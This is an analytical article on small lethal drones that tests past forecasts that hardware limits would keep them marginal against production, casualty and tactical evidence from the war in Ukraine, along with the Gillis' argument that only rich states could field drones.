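# Small military drones and the forecasts that hardware limits would hold them back

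## Small lethal drones and the three limits on them

A small lethal drone is an armed uncrewed aircraft light enough for a few soldiers to carry and launch. Some drop a grenade and fly home, but most crash into the target and explode. Armies and armed groups had such weapons well before 2020, and some analysts argued at the time that weak batteries, high cost or poor guidance would keep them marginal in war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both sides began to build small drones in very large numbers. The Australian Army Research Centre counts about 5,000 drones from seven Ukrainian companies in 2022, and 4.5 million of one type alone in 2025.

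### Four kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers everything from a quadcopter that fits in a backpack to an aircraft that needs a runway, and it is easy to use evidence about one to make a point about the other.

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its onboard camera, usually into the target. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that follows the fighting in Ukraine, also defines FPV drones as cheap and short-range. They developed from hobbyists' racing drones, and flying one well takes practice.

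A loitering munition flies over an area until a target appears, then dives onto it. Gettinger and Holland Michel surveyed these weapons in *Loitering Munitions* (2017), for Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone. The Israeli Harpy, an early model introduced around 1990, weighed 135 kilograms and targeted radars. By 2017 manufacturers were selling much smaller ones to infantry, including the 2.5-kilogram American Switchblade. These are hard to distinguish clearly from FPV drones. Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a Center for a New American Security study of the war in Ukraine, groups both as single-use drones and separates them by whether the design is military or commercial.

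A one-way attack drone, in the narrow sense, is a larger, long-range drone that also destroys itself when it strikes, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed. Gettinger's *One way attack* (2023) and Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* use the term more broadly, for nearly every expendable armed drone, including loitering munitions. The narrow sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a Shahed flying to a distant power station from a quadcopter flying to the next trench.

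The last type is the MALE (medium-altitude long-endurance) drone, such as the US Reaper and the Turkish TB2. These are big, reusable aircraft that release weapons and return to base. CNAS reports that Russian air defences shot down most of Ukraine's TB2s in the spring of 2022, that Russia's own Orion drones also took losses, and that both largely vanished from the battlefield. These losses support the claim that MALE drones cannot survive modern air defence, but they provide very little evidence about weapons that an army expects to lose every time it uses them.

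The forecasts at issue concern small lethal drones: FPV drones, loitering munitions that soldiers can carry, and hobby quadcopters that drop grenades.

### Power, link, target, price

Four features of a small drone matter to the argument.

The first limit on a small lethal drone is its power source. The aircraft has to lift its battery or fuel along with its warhead, so more range means less explosive. The Bard survey lists the Switchblade with a flight time of about twelve minutes and a range of 5 kilometres. The Harpy could fly for two hours and reach 400 kilometres, but it weighed more than fifty times as much. FPV drones also have short flight times, which *First Person View (FPV) Drones*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, attributes to a design that favours speed and agility.

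The control link is another limit. Pilots have traditionally steered small drones over a direct radio link that needs a clear line of sight, and only large MALE drones carried satellite links, according to *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). At very low altitude the ground degrades the signal, so a pilot can lose the picture just before impact. An enemy can also jam the signal with radio noise.

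Finding the target involves two tasks. Satellite navigation can bring a drone to a point on the map, unless someone jams that too. Hitting a particular truck near that point requires terminal guidance, which means steering in the last stretch before impact. Either a pilot does this through the camera or the drone's own software does it.

Price determines how many drones an army can afford to lose. Analysts often use the cost-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's spending divided by what the defender spends to stop the attack or loses to it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who was then at CNAS, gave the standard example in *Counter-Swarm* (2015): a defender shoots down a thousand-dollar drone with a million-dollar missile. That ratio is one to a thousand, so the defender would run out of money first.

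### What the sceptics had to go on

A hardware-constraint dismissal is a forecast that a technology will stay marginal because a physical, cost or industrial limit will persist. Sceptics of small drones relied on three such limits, and had decent evidence for each from before 2020.

On power, doubters claimed that a small aircraft cannot carry enough energy to take a useful warhead a useful distance. T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University who had served 30 years in the Marine Corps, believed in small drones but took this objection seriously. In *Future War* (2014), he reported the doubters' point that even a Tomahawk cruise missile carries only a 1,000-pound warhead, and that commercial drones carried far less, mostly over much shorter distances.

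Sceptics argued that a drone good enough to fight with would cost about as much as a missile. The Switchblade cost around $70,000 by the Bard estimate, about two-thirds of the price of the Hellfire missile that big drones fire. Britain spent an estimated $300 million on a loitering munition called Fire Shadow before deciding that the technology was not mature. Given these examples, sceptics could reasonably doubt that anyone would produce a cheap version.

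The guidance limit arises because jamming can cut off a drone's pilot, and replacing the pilot with software requires trusting the software. The US Air Force faced the second problem in LOCAAS, a programme begun in the 1990s to build a small autonomous munition that would hunt mobile missile launchers. It dropped the programme in the early 2000s because it judged the lack of human oversight too great a risk.

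A related claim was that only a rich state with an advanced arms industry could build such weapons, supply them and train people to use them. Hammes himself made a similar claim about one class of drone in *The Future of Warfare* (2014), writing that weapons like the Harpy were expensive enough that any major deployment would need a well-funded state military.

These limits are stronger together. A longer range calls for a bigger aircraft, protection against jamming adds to the price, and a higher price means fewer drones. The sceptic only has to show that one drone cannot be cheap, long-range and jam-resistant at once. The main question is whether it needs to be. In Ukraine both armies faced this choice with their commercial drones and, according to CNAS, bought more drones instead of paying for protection against electronic attack.

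### The record before February 2022

The idea is about fifty years old. In 1973 the US defence research agency DARPA, inspired by cheap model aircraft, began a project called AXILLARY. Its drones were meant to circle until an enemy radar switched on and then dive into it, all without a pilot. AXILLARY and its successors never produced a working weapon, which Gettinger blames on budget cuts and a drift towards more complicated designs, but they probably influenced the Harpy.

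Non-state groups instead got cheap armed drones by adapting ones sold in shops. In 2016, according to Ware's *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (2019), Islamic State killed two Kurdish Peshmerga fighters in northern Iraq in its first successful drone attack in combat. The next year it announced a dedicated drone unit. The Economist, in a February 2018 article excerpted in Law in Action's *How to Swarm your Enemy*, counted more than 200 attacks in videos the group posted in 2017, many of them by quadcopters dropping grenades. A group without an arms industry could therefore sustain a drone campaign. Outsiders can't tell from the videos how well the campaign worked, because the group chose which attacks to post and they don't know how many failed.

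On 5 January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russian forces at the Khmeimim and Tartus bases in Syria. They were crude fixed-wing aircraft with three-metre wingspans and lawnmower engines. The Economist put their range at 100 kilometres and their cost at perhaps a couple of thousand dollars each. Ware calls the attack a swarm, but drones in a swarm coordinate with one another without a pilot for each, and these each followed their own pre-programmed satellite-navigation route. The attack makes two of the three limits, price and range, look weaker. The drones were cheap, and they could fly far because the builders used fuel engines and accepted a bigger airframe. Guidance looks as hard as before, because the drones flew to a fixed place, which is much easier than finding a moving vehicle.

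The first real test between states came in Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over. Azerbaijan had apparently used the Israeli Harop, a successor to the Harpy, there in April 2016, when Armenia's defence ministry blamed a drone for killing seven volunteers on a bus. In the much larger war of 2020, Azerbaijan sent loitering munitions against air defences first. Once those were gone, it could attack tanks and other heavy equipment with relative impunity, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. But the Harop is a long-range weapon bought from a foreign arms company, so a sceptic could accept the importance of what happened in 2020 and still doubt that cheap, soldier-carried drones would matter much.

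By the time of the invasion, Russia and Ukraine also had years of experience with small militarised drones (Irregular Warfare Center, *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*).

### The people who expected small drones to matter

Hammes was the most persistent of them. In July 2014 he wrote that US forces should expect cheap autonomous drones to attack them on every combat deployment "within the decade". That November he forecast that small, smart, inexpensive drones would dominate the air and sea "within a decade or two", and the ground later. His main argument was an analogy with aircraft, which were fragile, short-ranged and lightly armed in the early 1920s but had made the battleship nearly irrelevant by the early 1940s. However, he chose a technology that succeeded, and many other fragile technologies from the 1920s failed.

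Hammes made his fullest statement in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), a paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper addressed the three limits fairly directly. He admitted that small drones carry little, and hoped for better explosives and batteries. On cost, he noted that the US Army was paying about $10,000 for a fuze that turns an artillery shell into a precision weapon, and predicted that commercial drones would cost much less than that and outrange the guns. On guidance, he argued that autonomous drones would need no link and so would be immune to jamming. He also thought that a factory with a hundred fast 3D printers could make 10,000 drones a day.

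David Hambling, a technology journalist, reached a similar conclusion by looking at consumer electronics. His book *Swarm Troopers* came out in December 2015 with the subtitle "How small drones will conquer the world". Drone Wars UK's *Book Review* (2017) sums up the thesis as small drones becoming a "smartphone with wings": phone-makers had already paid to shrink processors and cameras, so a drone built from the same parts would improve quickly and cost little. The publisher's description on Tattered Cover's page for *Swarm Troopers* (2015) gives a figure of $1,000 each for drones that anybody could build. Hambling's main worry was that defence ministries like big programmes and distrust off-the-shelf equipment, which he thought had slowed armed drones down before.

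Scharre argued in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014) and a series of later articles that many cheap machines could together do what a few expensive ones did. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015) he wrote that individual drones need not survive so long as the group does. This answers the sceptics' dilemma over price and protection. He hedged more than the others. He wanted a mix of cheap and expensive weapons, described swarm warfare as "only in the very earliest stages of development", and listed jamming among the ways to break up a swarm.

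Some optimistic forecasts did not address the hardest technical problems. In *Robotic Swarms in Offensive Maneuver* (2017), Hurst, a US Army Reserve captain writing in a military journal, asked readers to assume that drones had 12 to 24 hours of power and could communicate with each other, then planned battles on that basis. He still expected armies to stay mostly human for at least two more decades.

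### Judging an old forecast

Judging a forecast fairly means recording what it claimed, which drones it covered, by when, and with what hedges before looking at what happened. It also means checking whether the forecaster's reason held up.

Hammes's July 2014 forecast can be proved wrong because it names a victim, a frequency and a deadline that fell around 2024. His 2016 claim that small, cheap weapons "may be able to dominate combat" is hedged and has no date, so it is hard to imagine an event that would refute it. He was right that drones would become abundant and cheap, but his reasoning holds up less well. IISS attributes the present scale of production to affordable off-the-shelf electronics, motors and batteries, and CNAS found in 2024 that human pilots still flew most of the drones in Ukraine, in coordinated teams rather than swarms. Sceptics' reasoning should be checked in the same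 way. A sceptic who correctly said that jamming would be a serious problem may still have been wrong that it would keep the weapon marginal.

The verdict also depends on whether the forecaster denied that drones would be important or only that they would be revolutionary. A marginal weapon is one whose absence would change little. An important weapon makes an army significantly more effective. This is roughly the definition of a military innovation that Pettyjohn adopts, and she notes that it is a lower bar than a revolution in military affairs. A revolutionary weapon changes how armies organise and fight, though the meaning of "revolutionary" is itself disputed. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026), in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, distinguish a revolution in military affairs from a military revolution.

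People who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether drones are revolutionary. Pettyjohn concluded that drones' transformation of the battlefield in Ukraine was evolutionary. A trainer who had spent two years with Ukraine's forces replied, in NCUO's *The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine*, that it was clearly a revolution. In August 2026 an article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) denied that armed drones were revolutionising war, though five months earlier IISS had described drones as the largest single source of casualties in Ukraine. It is therefore still possible to defend a 2018 forecast that small drones would not revolutionise war, but much harder to defend one that they would stay marginal.

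## What small drones have done in Ukraine since 2022

A forecast that small drones would stay marginal could prove right if armies built only a few thousand, if they built millions that rarely hurt anyone, or if drones hurt many people without changing how anyone fights. Checking it requires figures on production, on the share of casualties and wrecked equipment that drones cause, and on how many drones hit their targets, as well as evidence of what soldiers now do differently. Most of these figures come from the Ukrainian government or army, which have an interest in making their drones look good, so outside counts are valuable where they exist.

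### How many drones the two sides build

In 2022 soldiers mostly used small drones to find targets for artillery. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces eight phases of development since then, from simple reconnaissance aircraft to weapons that AI partly coordinates. At the end of 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to build about a million drones a year, roughly 200 times what Ukrainian companies had made in 2022, and met scepticism. In July 2026 he said output was 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*).

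Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in a November 2026 interview that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year, not counting bomber drones, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. RBC-Ukraine covered the interview in *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). His estimate is about double the 4.5 million that the Australian Army Research Centre gives for 2025.

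Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, describes a ministry statement about purchasing, although its headline suggests faster growth in production. The ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. A state agency can buy far more drones without factories making that many more, for example by taking over orders that army units or charities used to place.

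Figures for Russia are less reliable because they are Ukrainian estimates of Russian plans. The Ukrainian General Staff said that Russia intended to build over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. Bloomberg reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 7.3 million.

Launch counts provide a rough check on both countries' production figures. Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* compiles four years of General Staff daily reports. By that count, Russia launched 2,330 FPV drones a day in January 2025 and more than 10,000 a day in June 2026, or 301,000 that month. Ukraine launched about 50% more, or roughly 450,000, which brings the combined total to about 25,000 a day. At the June rate, Ukraine would use about 5.4 million a year, and Euromaidan Press projects 3.8 million for Russia. Both armies therefore seem to launch far fewer drones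 than their factories supposedly make. Some drones never work, some go to training or storage, and some of the production figures may be inflated.

### What share of the losses drones cause

The war began as an artillery war. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, attribute more than 70% of Ukrainian losses in 2022 to Russian firepower. By June 2022, Russian guns were killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day and wounding up to 500. Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), which takes both figures from the Ifri study. Kostiuk and colleagues worked from open sources, data on weapons technology, and interviews with soldiers, officials and companies,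 and their figures are expert estimates, not casualty counts.

The pro-Russian website LostArmour keeps a fairly detailed log of strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report 898 strikes for 2022 and 2023 combined and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery, including rocket launchers. These totals are small compared with the number of FPV launches, but the targets were expensive.

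Most estimates of the share of losses caused by drones in 2025 fall between 60% and 80%. Ifri's *Design, Destroy, Dominate* attributes 60 to 70% of all losses of people and equipment to drones. It puts their share of the armoured vehicles, artillery and air defences lost in Nagorno-Karabakh, the most drone-heavy war before 2022, at around 45%. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes 60 to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment and about 80% of casualties to drones. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, put the share at 70 to 80% of the dead and wounded on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). These estimates probably all come from the same Ukrainian officers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

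Two pieces of evidence are harder to dismiss as Ukrainian promotion. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* relays data from a medical facility near the eastern city of Pokrovsk, where FPV attacks along roads caused 70% of injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. The data come from a single unnamed facility in a heavily attacked sector and would miss anyone who died before reaching it. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, advises NATO armies against buying FPV drones, yet he accepts that drones probably cause roughly 60 to 70% of casualties. He adds that this figure covers every type of drone, so the FPV share must be lower.

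The official claims for 2026 are higher and more precise. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that drones made 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). The defence ministry also claims that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives monthly figures, from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. Units upload a video of every strike to DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and staff at Brave1, a state defence-innovation body, verify it.

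These monthly counts can be compared with totals for Russian casualties from all causes. Fedorov, while still minister, gave a total for April that covered only soldiers killed or seriously wounded, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). The General Staff has a total for June. For July, i24NEWS's *Russian forces make minimal gains despite record casualties, missile launches in July* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's estimate that Russia took 37.85 square kilometres and suffered 1,132 casualties for each, or about 42,800 in total. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month for 2026.

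| Period in 2026 | Casualties the ministry credits to drones | Casualties from all causes | Source of the total | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, monthly average | 30,224 | 30,000–34,000 | CSIS | 89–100% |
| April | 33,961 | 35,203 (dead and seriously wounded only) | Fedorov, in the Kyiv Independent | 96% |
| June | 27,072 | 39,300 | General Staff, in Euromaidan Press | 69% |
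| July | 30,272 | about 42,800 | Institute for the Study of War, in i24NEWS | 71% |

Drones caused anywhere from about two-thirds of Russian casualties to nearly all of them, depending on which casualty total the same drone count is compared with. The ministry's count of casualties caused by drones fell by about 3,500 from May to June, while the General Staff's total for all causes rose to its highest since March 2025. A difference in how the two offices count is a more plausible explanation than a sudden drop in the share caused by drones, particularly since one total leaves out lightly wounded men and another includes them.

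Counting from video has its own problems. Video can show that a drone reached a man, but often not how badly it hurt him or whether another weapon had already wounded him. Two drones can also hit the same man. Because every FPV drone carries a camera, an army can log drone strikes far more completely than shells, which probably inflates Fedorov's 95%. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the Drone Line* (2025) argues that FPV drones also drew outsized attention because they film their own strikes, although their reputation has become more deserved over time.

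Official counts of equipment losses also far exceed what outsiders can confirm. The General Staff claims that Russia has lost 12,066 tanks since the invasion, of which Euromaidan Press lists 4,394 as confirmed. An earlier Euromaidan Press analysis says the official numbers are generally higher than open-source counts, but that foreign intelligence services have lent them credibility. Casualty totals agree more closely, with CSIS and the General Staff both putting Russian casualties at about 1.4 million by June 2026. Estimates of deaths vary much more. For 2025 alone, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said 110,000 Russians died, while Euromaidan Press says 182,000.

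Drones appear to have caused under a tenth of casualties in 2022 and a clear majority by 2025, probably 60 to 80%. The share may be higher in 2026. CSIS cites "some estimates" of over 90%, but the Kyiv Independent still puts the share for small drones at around 80%.

### How often a drone hits

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics. Of the drones his team launched, 43% reached the right target and exploded. Enemy jamming caused most of the failures. Jajcay puts the success rate at 20 to 30% if it includes missions the team turned down in advance because of weather, faults or interference. This implies that the team flew between about half and 70% of the requested missions.

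At a 43% hit rate, a team launches about 2.3 drones per hit. About a quarter of this team's drones also arrived with a fault that stopped them taking off. If it could not repair any of these, it used about three drones per hit. These figures are for one team in one of the most dangerous sectors, before it had fibre-optic drones, which enemies cannot jam.

Jajcay's more damaging observation is that the vast majority of his team's flights went to finish off targets that another weapon had already struck, usually a mortar or a reusable drone dropping a munition. Fewer than a tenth were missions that only an FPV drone could have done. This matters for the casualty shares because if a mortar disables a vehicle and an FPV drone then burns it, a video-based count may credit the drone with the whole loss. If a bomber drone made the first strike, the loss counts toward drones either way.

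RUSI's interviews with Ukrainian officers produced a much lower success rate for long-range one-way attack drones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 of these drones against a well-defended site, about ten arrive. They fly for hours through air defences, so their success rate is weak evidence of how FPV drones perform when crossing a few kilometres of front.

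### Why most drones can miss and still cause most of the losses

Drones can have a low hit rate and still cause a high share of losses. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of drones launched, while the share of losses is the losses that drones cause divided by the losses that all weapons cause. A drone that crashes into a tree therefore lowers the hit rate but does not change the share of losses.

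In June 2026, for example, Ukraine launched about 450,000 FPV drones, and the ministry credits drones of all types with 27,072 Russian casualties, or about one for every 17 FPV launches. The real rate for FPV drones is a little lower, because bomber drones caused some of those casualties. Drones still caused 69% of the General Staff's total of 39,300 casualties.

If better jamming had halved the drones' success rate to 3%, they would still have caused about 13,500 casualties, and with the other weapons unchanged, their share would have dropped only to 53%. To push drones back down to a tenth of casualties, as in 2022, Russia would have had to cut their success to one casualty in about 330 launches. The official numbers used here may be too high, but they don't have to be exact to show that launching many drones can make up for a high failure rate.

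The 6% is far below Jajcay's 43% partly because not every hit causes a casualty. Crews also aim at vehicles, guns, shelters and equipment, and he says they often hit targets that are already wrecked.

Artillery gives a useful sense of scale, because most shells miss too. In the summer of 2024 Russian guns fired about 45,000 rounds a day, by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans' figures. CSIS estimates Ukrainian casualties at 525,000 to 625,000 from February 2022 to June 2026, which is fewer than 400 a day on average. Even if shells had caused every one of them, that rate of fire would mean more than 110 rounds per casualty. One casualty in 17 is a terrible result for a guided missile but looks good next to a shell. (Whether it is also good value depends on what each one costs, which is a separate argument.)

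Crews can also see when they have missed, and in 2024 Russian crews launched Lancets or similar munitions one after another at the same target until one struck. A Ukrainian drone-hunter near Kostiantynivka told Reuters that 54 drones had attacked a single target within an hour. An attack like that can destroy its target even if fewer than 2% of the drones hit.

### Smaller assaults and a wider kill zone

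Drones have also changed how infantry attack. Firsov told RBC-Ukraine that Russians advanced in groups of 30 to 50 men at the start of the war, and that these have gradually shrunk to groups of two to four. He attributes this to the number of drones. Battalion and brigade commanders have screens that constantly show who is moving where, and an FPV drone can catch almost anyone. CSIS similarly reports that Russia sends up to half a dozen soldiers forward at a time to slip between Ukrainian positions. Ukrainian commanders typically send no infantry into the zone on foot.

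Soldiers and analysts use "kill zone" for the strip around the front where drones make almost any movement dangerous. Analysts at Re: Russia describe it as up to 20 kilometres wide, and CSIS as roughly 20 to 40. It can widen quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones in large numbers in January 2026, which let FPV drones threaten supply lines further back. On 1 February SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine, and those strikes began to lose effectiveness.

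Drones can disrupt supply lines without destroying many vehicles. In July 2025 a Ukrainian soldier said that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk. According to the Institute for the Study of War, that was enough to make troops carry their supplies in on foot. Drones also delay the evacuation of the wounded. The chief doctor of a hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that the threat to vehicles had pushed the average evacuation time past three days, and that he had once received a soldier who had worn a tourniquet for more than two months. Ukraine increasingly uses wheeled or tracked robots for supply and evacuation. They carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026 and, according to Euromaidan Press, 12,500 in May.

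Large armoured attacks have mostly stopped. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains why massing troops no longer works well. An armoured attack needs tanks, infantry and engineers together, but defenders can now destroy the engineers' vehicles long before they reach the front. Defenders in neighbouring sectors can also fire on the attackers, so concentrating troops no longer guarantees a local advantage. One Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that his T-72 now sits under netting and serves as a fixed artillery piece.

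Counts of wrecked vehicles understate the effect of drones because they leave out tanks that stay hidden. By the General Staff's count, Russian tank losses fell from 3,678 in 2024 to 1,813 in 2025, and Euromaidan Press projects 1,180 for 2026. Losses fell because Russia sends fewer tanks into range, not because tanks have become safer, and its tank force is larger than before the war. The military analyst Rob Lee cautioned in the same Reuters article that it is too soon to write tanks off, since armies still use them in towns and in bad weather, and another change in technology could let them move again.

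Drones were only one cause of this dispersal. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans note that Ukrainian units were already spreading out in 2022 to avoid Russian shells, and that Russia had to disperse its ammunition once Ukraine received long-range Western rocket launchers. CSIS found that the main offensives of early 2026 advanced 50 to 90 metres a day, compared with 3,000 to more than 7,000 in the opening months of 2022. It attributes the slowdown to minefields, fortifications and heavy shelling as well as drones. The case for drones as the main cause is strongest for the most recent changes: the tiny assault groups, the depth of the zone and the hidden tanks.

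### What shells, mines and glide bombs still do

The 2025 estimates imply that weapons other than drones still caused 20 to 40% of casualties, and the June 2026 figures imply about 30%. If drones cause the "over 90 percent" that CSIS cites, other weapons cause less than 10%. None of these estimates divides the remainder between shells, mines, bombs and bullets.

Russia's rate of fire is easier to establish, and it has not collapsed. Besides firing 45,000 artillery rounds a day in mid-2024, Russia dropped more than 40,000 glide bombs that year, an average of 109 a day. These are large bombs with wings and satellite guidance that aircraft release from 40 to 70 kilometres away. By mid-2026 the rate was nearly 240 a day, according to Euromaidan Press. Glide bombs cannot chase a moving vehicle, but they can collapse a building that an FPV drone would barely damage.

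Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that drones complement Russian artillery and have not replaced it. To test whether the Lancet had reduced the need for shells, they compared weekly Lancet strikes with weekly shelling in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Shelling tended to be lower in weeks with more Lancet strikes, with correlations of around −0.3. When they checked whether the drop in shelling followed the Lancet strikes, the effect was in the expected direction but too weak to rule out chance. They note that Russia kept working to get more shells throughout, which suggests that drones had not taken over artillery's job.

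Mines and drones often contribute to the same loss. During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, mines immobilised vehicles that Russian drones and other weapons then destroyed. Some drones also lay mines, according to Fried's Hudson Institute paper *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*. In both cases, assigning the loss to one weapon is arbitrary. Artillery also has effects that casualty figures don't capture, such as keeping soldiers under cover, and it works in the rain, fog and darkness that ground most FPV drones. Jajcay could not remember his team striking any target beyond mortar range.

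It is not yet settled how much drones contributed to Ukraine's better results in 2026. In April, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukraine had gained an advantage in battlefield drones that was probably helping to halt Russian advances, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026). A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gave some of the credit to improved drone use, but much more to Ukraine's better coordination of drones with infantry, artillery and other weapons.

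## The argument that only rich states could build and run them

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two political scientists, made one of the fullest cases that few countries would be able to fight effectively with drones. They circulated it as a working paper in 2014, while both were graduate students, and published it in the journal Security Studies as *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They disagreed with the many scholars and officials who believed that drones would spread quickly, because they were cheap, simple and full of commercial parts, and that this would shift military power towards poorer states. Andrea Gilli had recently been more enthusiastic about drones himself. In *Drones for Europe* (2014), he recalled claiming a year earlier that an "unmanned revolution in military technology" was under way.

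### Parts, aircraft and support

The Gillis treated parts, aircraft and support as separate problems. Even if the parts were cheap and easy to buy, they argued, a manufacturer would need laboratories, test sites and experience to make them work together as a reliable weapon, and it could not easily borrow these from other industries. An army would also need data links, ground stations, trained staff and a doctrine before the weapon was much use. In Good Authority's *So what if Iranian drones did strike Syria?* (2016), they called such obstacles "ecosystem challenges", a term from the management scholar Ron Adner. They also compared counting a country's drones without this support to counting its trains without looking at its railways.

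They tested the theory on surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, and concluded that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. Loitering munitions overlap with small lethal drones, so the article is not only about big aircraft. The British loitering munition Fire Shadow, which was abandoned, fits the finding well.

The argument's weak point was its definition of a combat-effective drone. The working paper required such a drone to withstand enemy counter-measures. An army that expects to lose nearly every drone it launches does not need drones that can do this, as Scharre was already arguing in 2015.

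Most of the Gillis' evidence came from large aircraft. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an excerpt from their article that ran in The Diplomat in April 2016, they wrote that using a single Reaper or Global Hawk (a large US surveillance drone) takes 300 to 600 highly skilled ground staff. A military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars. Even the United States, with far more satellites than any other country, could not fly more than two Global Hawks at a time over some regions. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Global Hawk helped track and destroy 40% of Iraq's tanks while flying 3% of the surveillance missions, but the Gillis argued that it would have made no real difference without the supporting satellites, command centres and fighter jets.

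Their main industrial example was France, which they ranked second only to the United States in military technology. From the late 1990s the French government paid for several programmes to match American and Israeli long-range surveillance drones, some with Israeli partners. All the programmes failed, and in 2013 France decided to buy the Reaper.

A month after the excerpt, in another article for The Diplomat, they reviewed the countries that were supposedly catching up. Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's 20-year-old predecessor, and was trying to buy the Reaper instead. Russia could hit only stationary targets with its drones. Iran had a long record of showing off fake weapons. Iraq had bought armed drones from China, and its first strike with them killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters.

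### What they forecast, and how the hedges faded

The Gillis made a cautious forecast in the 2014 version. In its conclusion, which Anderson (2014) excerpted in *Readings*, a post on the legal site Lawfare, they wrote that drone warfare was unlikely to spread quickly or change the global distribution of power "at least in the short term". They accepted that breakthroughs could make drones cheaper and easier to build, but thought the history of warfare gave reason for scepticism.

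The popular versions were blunter. The April 2016 excerpt ends with the forecast that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate", and gives no date. In May they accepted that drones would keep spreading, but wrote that only the richest and most advanced countries would be able to use drones that could affect the global distribution of power. They argued that wars between states fought with drones were not viable "at present or on the near future", and that armed groups had no need for sophisticated drones because mortars and car bombs were far more cost-effective. The "toy-like" drones that anyone could buy online for a few hundred dollars, they added, were "not going to destroy U.S. Army battalions, overseas bases or U.S. cities".

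The 2014 wording is hard to fault, since small drones had little effect on wars between states for several more years. The later wording is much easier to test. Toy-like drones have not destroyed an American battalion. But a battalion has at most about a thousand soldiers, and Ukraine's defence ministry credits its drones with about 30,000 Russian casualties a month in the first half of 2026. Even if that figure is three times too high, the casualties would equal about ten battalions of soldiers a month. Some of those drones are larger and more expensive than the ones the Gillis had in mind, but many are closely related to hobby aircraft.

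### Turkey, Iran and Russia

The Gillis were soon proved wrong about Turkey. A Turkish company was already flying the TB2 when they wrote, and by 2020 the drone had seen combat in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. The TB2 is a medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drone, so its success is evidence against the Gillis' general claim but not about small lethal drones.

Drone strikes spread too. In *Drone warfare*, a 2022 brief for the NATO Defense College, Gilli counts more than 1,040 recorded strikes in the fight for western Libya between April and November 2019. Neither Libyan side had the industry or the satellites that the 2016 argument called for, but both got help from abroad. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates gave one side logistics and infrastructure, and the other side did better after it received drones, electronic warfare systems and air defences. Foreign sponsors can therefore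 supply both the aircraft and much of the support, so a forecast of which countries can build drones does little to predict which will use them.

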